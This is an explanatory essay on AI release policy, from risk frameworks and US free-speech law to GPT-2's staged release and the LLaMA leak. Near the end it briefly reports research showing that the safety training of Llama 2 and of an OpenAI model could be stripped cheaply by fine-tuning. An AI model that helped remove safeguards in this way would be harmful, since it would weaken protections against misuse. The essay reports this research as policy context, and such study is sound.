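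Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Many scientific advances also began with someone who ignored prevailing opinion. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier times were probably too obedient, so some extra boldness helped. Neither side has counted the cases, but AI companies compete to release models first, so excessive obedience is probably not their main problem.

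### The vulnerable world and the surveillance it might need

The case for much stronger state power comes from a thought experiment. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons need kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

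He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, which today would be more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

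If the hypothesis is true, safety requires far stronger policing and global government. The more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to build both. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not claim that this reason outweighs the objections.

The objections to state restraint are serious. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or help a majority punish people who live differently. A world government under bad rulers might never allow a better alternative. Even if a state left the system mostly switched off, a later government could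 turn it on, so Bostrom calls this option "turnkey totalitarianism."

While only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, officials can control releases by monitoring those companies and their data centers, without monitoring everyone else. Bostrom suggests a similar approach to biology, in which a few closely monitored firms would make DNA to order and the machines that make it would not be on open sale. Hosted access to an AI model is much the same, because customers can use the model without getting a copy of it.

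Restraint becomes harder as training becomes cheaper. Suppose a model as dangerous as Tarn-4 costs $100 million to train today, and the cost of matching it falls tenfold each year. After four years it would cost $10,000, and an authority that still wanted to prevent every such model would have to watch a very large number of people. If the cost only halved each year, it would take about 13 years to fall that far. A release rule could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability while restricting liberty only modestly, but preventing it permanently might require the surveillance that critics fear.

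Even the milder system gives officials the power to decide who gets the best models. They could favor friendly companies or let only the government use some abilities. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument about one kind of disaster still has to estimate how likely these new powers are to cause another.

### Permissionless innovation and the cost of waiting

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued for the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. Because nobody can list the benefits of an experiment in advance, he argues, requiring proof of safety will block many good ideas without anyone noticing. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, existing laws and changes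 in people's habits.

Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided to leave online commerce largely to private companies, and entrepreneurs built businesses that no licensing official would have thought to approve. The policy also allowed fraud and loss of privacy, but governments could pass laws against these later. His argument is persuasive where people can survive a mistake and learn from it. He accepts an exception for threats of grave and irreversible harm, and the dispute over Tarn-4 is largely about whether the model poses such a threat.

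Delay can also lead to deaths, as it did when the FDA held up useful drugs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers with access to Tarn-4 would save 2,000 lives a year. Holding the model back for a six-month safety review would then mean 1,000 more deaths. Suppose also that an unreviewed release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic that kills two million people, and that the review would halve this chance. The review would then prevent 1,000 deaths on average, as many as the delay would cause. If the chance of a pandemic were one in a hundred, the review would prevent 10,000 deaths on average, and if it were one in a hundred thousand, only 10.

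The six months may be too pessimistic, however, because a drug that researchers design with Tarn-4 still has to go through years of trials, and a later start in the laboratory need not delay the drug by the same amount. The authority could also let selected hospitals and laboratories use the model during the review, since delay is most harmful when a rule keeps everyone out.

Thierer's advice to wait for evidence of harm has a further difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Because governments will often be wrong, he recommended that they make choices they can correct later at low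 cost. He did not conclude that they should ban technologies early.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, control can go from easy to impossible in less than a day, while the effects may become clear only months later. Collingridge's advice therefore favors starting with hosted access. It also counts against a permanent licensing system, because agencies and companies that have learned to satisfy them tend to defend the rules they know.

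### Resilience instead of restricted access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should put more effort into withstanding the misuse of AI than into restricting access to it. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also think that restrictions on access will fail as knowledge spreads and costs fall. While the restrictions last, they argue, a few companies will run the systems everyone depends on, so a single fault or break-in could affect many people.

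Fraudulent email illustrates their alternative. A model asked to write a persuasive message often cannot distinguish advertising from fraud. The email service can check the sender's address and the suspicious link, and can stop the message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Governments could likewise help hospitals repair their software and laboratories detect new diseases. These measures would be useful even if the fears about AI turned out to be wrong.

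Such defenses are the better investment where defenders can respond quickly. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw in a day, though many hospitals take months to install the fix. Biological defenses take longer to develop, and even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived unusually fast, took about eleven months. Defenses against a new virus would have to be in place before anyone released it, but governments often neglect to pay for protection against disasters that have not happened.

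Resilience and restraint can also support each other. If Tarn gives software companies and health agencies access to its model two months before everyone else, they can find weaknesses and fix some of them before attackers can use the model. But this works only if Tarn is made to wait or agrees to, and if the defenders use the time.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. He says in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet but might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Jones (2023) sets out two simple models in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

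In the simpler one, society uses advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, from *c₀* to *c = c₀e^(gT)*, and each year brings a risk *δ* of extinction, so humanity survives with probability *e^(−δT)*. If *u(c)* is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c*, society should choose the *T* that makes this as large as possible:

*e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))*

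Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the extra risk. The best stopping point is where

*u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ.*

Here *u′(c)* is the utility of a little extra consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

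How much well-being extra consumption adds depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as *γ*. If *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. If *γ* is 2 or more, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and utility approaches a ceiling it never exceeds.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, which he says is a made-up figure. AI is then worth using until the value of a year of life reaches 10 / 1 = 10. With logarithmic utility and today's consumption set at 1, that value is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4 and people are about 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With *γ* = 2 the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only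 57 percent richer. That takes four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. With *γ* = 3 the acceptable total risk is about 2 percent.

In the second model, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

| Curvature of utility (*γ*) | 10% annual growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
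|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. Gardiner's requirement that people care little about further gains therefore fits wealth fairly well when *γ* is high, but fits cures for fatal diseases poorly.

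Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. When Jones reduces the discount on the future, with *γ* = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. An acceptable risk that high is a reason to distrust the model. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, and Jones acknowledges that many would find the extinction risk worse.

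The blogger harsimony, in *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, points out two more assumptions: that society can make a collective decision about AI, and that it decides by adding up everyone's well-being. The first assumption doesn't hold for the ten developers who decide alone. Hansson would reject the second, because the total can be large even if some people only lose. It is not obvious who those people would be, because in the model the poor have more reason than the rich to take the gamble. Extra consumption does more for them, so the farmer might want AI sooner than Tarn's shareholders do.

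Jones also leaves out safety research, and notes that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. Most release rules involve a choice between selling Tarn-4 now and selling a safer version later, so his figures are a poor guide to how long Tarn should wait.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Jones's model can separate disagreements about values from disagreements about probabilities. Suppose two officials both use logarithmic utility, but the first puts the annual risk of extinction at 1 percent and the second at 2 percent. The first would use AI for 40 years. The second would not start, because 10 / 2 is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth. Their values are the same, so better evidence about the risk could bring them to agree. If they instead agreed on a risk of 1 percent, but the first used a *γ* of 1 and the second a *γ* of 2, the first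 would accept a total risk of 33 percent and the second about 4 percent. Studies of how people gamble with their own money would not show how much danger a government may accept on everyone's behalf.

Much of the disagreement between Thierer and supporters of precaution is about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, whether society could recover from it and how many good products a licensing system would block. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends largely on how fast defenders can respond, and the strength of the unilateralist's curse depends on how often different developers make the same mistakes. How likely officials are to misuse their power over releases is also a factual question, but people who value liberty for its own sake would object to that power even if officials never misused it.

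Consent is mainly a question of values. Someone who believes that nobody may risk a stranger's life without giving that stranger a fair share of the benefits will not change their mind because the odds improve slightly. Whether a death from a delayed cure counts as much as a death from an attack is also mainly a question of values, as is how much worse extinction is than the deaths of the people now alive.

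Both kinds of disagreement affect who should bear the burden of proof. When the evidence on a model like Tarn-4 is unclear, a rule that lets the developer proceed will sometimes allow a disaster, and a rule that makes the developer wait will sometimes block a harmless model. Testing can show how often each mistake is likely to happen, but legislators still have to decide how many harmless models they would block to prevent one disaster.

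## When constitutional law lets a government stop a publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech or of the press, which limits legislators' power to stop people from speaking. Courts apply it most strictly to a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Someone libeled by a newspaper can sue for damages afterwards, but a judge will almost never stop the newspaper from printing the story. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. If it does, a ban on release might have to meet the same strict standard.

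### Two secrets: the Vietnam War and the hydrogen bomb

The Supreme Court held in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government generally may not block a publication in advance, with a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

In 1971 the New York Times began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, which Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The Nixon administration went to court to stop the Times and then the Washington Post. Within three weeks the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) held that the government had failed to overcome the "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint.

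The six justices in the majority disagreed about when the government could ban a publication in advance. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed almost no such bans. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, would have allowed one only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. White and Thurgood Marshall also noted that Congress had declined to give the government power to stop such publications. The ruling is still good law.

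In 1979 a magazine called The Progressive planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The government said the article contained secrets and asked for an injunction, a court order forbidding publication. In March, Judge Robert Warren granted one covering the technical passages in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He doubted that anyone could build a bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He held that this met Stewart's test. This time the government could also rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which let courts forbid such disclosures.

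According to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

The injunction lasted about six months. Then other newspapers printed the secret, the government dropped its case, and The Progressive ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so his decision doesn't bind other judges. It is still probably the best American precedent for stopping the publication of dangerous technical information. It also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once somebody else has the same information.

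### What a licensing board must do

Films in Maryland once needed the approval of a state board of censors. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed one without asking. The state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the system had too few safeguards. The Court set conditions for a scheme of this kind:

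1. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the license or go to court.
2. Any ban before the court's decision must be brief, and may only keep things as they are.
3. The court must decide promptly.
4. The censor, not the speaker, has the burden of proof.

Other rulings also require the law to give officials clear criteria, so that they cannot refuse a license just because they dislike the speaker. The Freedman conditions do not apply to every permit. In 2002 the Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without meeting those conditions, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say.

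Drug approval works almost the other way round, because the company has the burden of proof and must sue to challenge a refusal by the FDA. If releasing a model counts as speech, and the agency judges what the model might tell people, an approval system like the FDA's would probably be unconstitutional.

### When computer code is speech

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the version of a program that people can read. According to the appeals court's opinion, *176 F.3d 1132*, the State Department told him he needed an export license.

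In 1999 the court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, according to *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press). She also found that officials could delay publication indefinitely without clear criteria. But that September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then relaxed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still quote Fletcher's opinion, but it is not a precedent.

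Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules and won a ruling that still stands. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it chose a fairly lenient test called intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that its rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that it does not burden much more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules passed.

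A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court used that test to uphold an order against a man who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The law applied to him because of what the program could do, not because of any idea it expressed.

The most important recent case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making a pistol on a 3D printer. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun makers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not code that only performs a function. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it.

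Under Krause's test, a court considers the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what, if anything, it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files were or what ideas they expressed, and had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech.

The appeals court refused to rehear the case in April, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. Defense Distributed took the case to the Supreme Court in August, arguing in its *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (2026) that the appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech. In September the justices told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. If they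 take the case, their ruling could matter as much for model weights as for guns.

### What judges have said about AI

The Supreme Court has discussed AI only in passing. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove or rank posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, but sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Two justices raised doubts about automated moderation in separate opinions, which are not binding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decided which posts those were, there might be no human choice left to protect. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose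 decisions their own programmers cannot explain.

A trial judge in Florida relied on Barrett a year later. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, called for a quick appeal and argued that Conway had misused Barrett's opinion. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

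In August 2026 a judge mostly sided with California over its law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors. The advocacy group EPIC (2026), which supported the state, reports that the companies had claimed a free-speech right to design their feeds that way. The order concerned features that keep people scrolling, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer is speech.

Scholars have made much broader claims than the judges have. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users have no right to receive it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, answers that people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and shape a model's limits. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, builds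 a related argument on a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as speech. Özden thinks Anthropic is also engaging in expression when it writes down the values it wants its Claude models to have and trains them accordingly.

The argument based on users' rights seems stronger because it doesn't depend on calling a machine a speaker. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. But people wrote that propaganda, so the case does not fully answer the argument made by Atkinson and his co-authors.

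### Four things Tarn might do

Suppose Congress let an agency forbid Tarn from publishing a paper about Tarn-4, selling access to the model, publishing its weights or running it internally. The First Amendment would treat these four acts very differently.

**A paper** is speech under settled law. If Tarn's researchers needed approval before publishing, the agency would have to follow the Freedman procedure and show that publication would do grave and nearly certain harm. The agency would almost surely lose if the paper described a new training method. It would have a better chance if the paper included a working, model-generated recipe for a virus. Even then, the case for a ban would cover only the recipe, just as Warren's order covered only part of Morland's article.

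**Selling access** is harder to classify because courts have not decided whether the output is speech. If it isn't, the government can regulate Tarn-4 like any other product. If it is, a rule against virus recipes restricts speech because of its content, and the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld such a restriction, a ban on giving expert training to terrorist groups. Blocking the whole model would be harder to defend, since that would also stop it from answering legal questions or helping with essays. Tarn would argue that a better filter is enough, and the agency would reply that the current one still lets some recipes through. If the output were speech and officials blocked the model because they disliked the political views in it, they would almost certainly lose.

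Under Krause's test, **publishing the weights** looks more like sharing a machine than explaining an idea. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that weights are only instructions for a computer, whereas people use source code to explain things to each other. But researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and the judges in the DVD case assumed that even machine-readable code can be speech between programmers. Another Lawfare article takes a broader view of free-speech protection and warns that careless AI laws will fail in court. Even if the First Amendment covers weights, a court might well apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger*. A rule that applied only to models shown to be able to help make weapons would have a good chance of passing that test. It is unclear whether the Freedman conditions would apply to a licensing system for weights, because the closest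 ruling, the *Bernstein* opinion, was withdrawn.

**Running the model internally** probably has the weakest protection, since Tarn is giving commands to its own computers and communicating with nobody else. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, an opinion article, sets out the possible objection that people use AI to make text, music and films, so a limit on computing also limits expression. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper in 1983, but mainly because the tax singled out the press. A limit on dangerous models that applied to every use would not single out the press.

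### Making a developer disclose

A law that makes Tarn publish a report doesn't silence it, so the cases on prior restraint don't apply. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
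| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws pass |

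Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the one that is easier for the state to pass, and he warned that xAI might win later. The appeals judges who heard the case in November seemed skeptical of xAI, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

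California's SB 53 may be more vulnerable, because it requires risk assessments as well as facts. The same appeals court blocked another California law that made online companies report how their services might harm children, reasoning that it forced them to give opinions. Whether Tarn-4 could help someone make a weapon is also partly a matter of opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists disagree about AI too. California can reply that SB 53 lets Tarn describe the risk in its own words and doesn't make any company repeat the government's view.

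### Fair procedure and clear authority

Even when a model isn't speech, the government cannot take away a company's property or liberty without due process. It must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond before it decides. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden that extra procedure would place on the government.

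In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago could destroy rotten poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue later. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors shut dangerous surface mines at once, because the owners could get a prompt review. An order to suspend Tarn-4 could probably work the same way. Congress can also create a special appeal procedure, as the pending FRONTIER Act would. Export-control law, which the government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026, exempts most decisions from ordinary court review, although a company can still bring constitutional claims.

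Due process also requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to print a gun was too vague. Krause disagreed, because a court can determine whether a particular file can program a printer to make a gun. A threshold of 10^26 operations is clear in the same way, but a ban on "unsafe models" with no further definition probably would not be.

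An agency or a president also needs legal authority to act. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. From 1984, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still explicitly leave some decisions to an agency, such as updating a technical threshold.

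The Court has also required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Requiring approval for every frontier model would very likely be such a decision, so an agency could not safely base it on a general law about consumer products or trade. The government has more freedom on national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied this requirement there.

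### How far one state can reach

The Constitution also limits states by giving Congress the power to regulate commerce between them. A state may not favor its own companies over those from elsewhere, and under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) it may not burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. These limits apply even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, whereas federal preemption requires that Congress or the Constitution override state law.

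California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens survived such a challenge in 2023, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. This ruling should help SB 53, which treats developers from California the same as those from elsewhere. A state order forbidding Tarn to release its model anywhere in the country would be much more vulnerable, because it would control business that takes place entirely in other states.

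Tarn could comply with a narrower order by blocking customers in one state. Defense Distributed already screens out most people in New Jersey, but anyone elsewhere who downloads an open-weight model can pass it on to people in the blocked state. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds in April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower law, so courts have less reason to rule on the original.

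### Proportionality in Europe

EU law has no equivalent of the American presumption against prior restraint. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, scientific research and business, but a law may limit any of them if it respects the core of the right and is proportionate. A court asks whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim and can achieve it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit.

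Tarn would not have to prove that its model is speech, because the freedom to run a business covers selling it. However, courts let governments restrict business more readily than expression. If customer checks and a better filter could make hosted access safe, a complete ban would be disproportionate. A ban on publishing the weights would be easier to justify, because Tarn cannot filter or withdraw copies that other people hold.

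Scientists can also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* points out that Article 10 of the Convention protects the sharing of research results, and argues that the code in AI models is itself speech. The claim about code is advocacy, not settled law. Research papers have firmer protection, but it is not absolute. The Dutch case over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper left open whether a government may demand an export license for a research paper.

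British courts stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. In 1991, the European Court of Human Rights held that this prior restraint was justified until the book appeared in the United States in July 1987, but not afterwards, because the information was no longer secret. A European order against publishing Tarn-4's weights would be similarly hard to defend once another developer had published an equally dangerous model.

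## From staged release to the first licensing proposals, 2019–2024

AI developers began withholding their own models several years before any government proposed restricting their release. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam in bulk.

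### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped that few would at first, giving everyone time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a plan to publish larger versions one at a time. A model's size is the number of weights, or parameters, it contains.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
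|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the models for OpenAI. Readers found the largest model's text only slightly more believable than the next largest's, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest model. The company also considered whether others could already build a model of that size, whether anyone was misusing the earlier versions, and how much demand there was for good uses.

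Many researchers were annoyed. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major laboratory was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before. Sam Bowman of New York University thought the decision would slow down research without making anyone safer in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, thought the dangers were still far away. Others approved, including Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, though he thought OpenAI had explained itself badly.

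The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI had made its decision. EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of possible dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had let journalists but not academics try the full model. OpenAI had also compared its decision to "responsible disclosure," in which a security researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. EFF pointed out that no company could issue a fix for fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest.

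By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy that month, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes how they rebuilt the training data that OpenAI had withheld. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since persuading Leahy made little difference once someone else had published.

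When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but nobody had found extremists doing this. OpenAI considered its own detector, which recognized about 95 percent of the model's text, too unreliable to use alone.

The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, in which case OpenAI held up useful research for nine months without preventing anything. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI concluded staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating. But starting with GPT-3 in 2020, it ran its most capable models on its own servers and sold access to them. OpenAI's chief executive said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman,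 2023) that this let the company act against misuse and protected its intellectual property. The policy served both safety and profit, so outsiders could not easily tell which had mattered more. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta said it would continue to share its research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*). In July it published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

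Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, thought Meta should have anticipated the leak of LLaMA. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg, they asked what the company had done to assess the risk. As an example, they said that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, complied with a request to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and in need of money. They also noted that people had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pornographic pictures of real women.

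Meta trained some versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Gade and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could undo this training for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. Safeguards on hosted models can also be removed. In the same year, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own customization service to strip the safeguards from one of its models, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could respond by screening what customers submitted to the service, while Meta could not repair the copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers.

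The senators accepted that there was also a good case for open weights. Outside researchers can find faults that the developer missed. With the weights, they can examine how the model works internally and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model during a study. EFF had made a similar point in 2019 about BERT, a language model that Google had published in full and that other researchers were building on within six months.

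Open weights also help smaller companies compete, since they can adapt a model that they could not afford to train. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone else. And when only a few companies hold the weights, those companies decide what everyone else's AI will refuse to discuss. In the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer, the defender of permissionless innovation, called the senators' letter a threat to open-source AI. He argued that open models are an easy target because officials find them hard to control and rival companies would like them to disappear.

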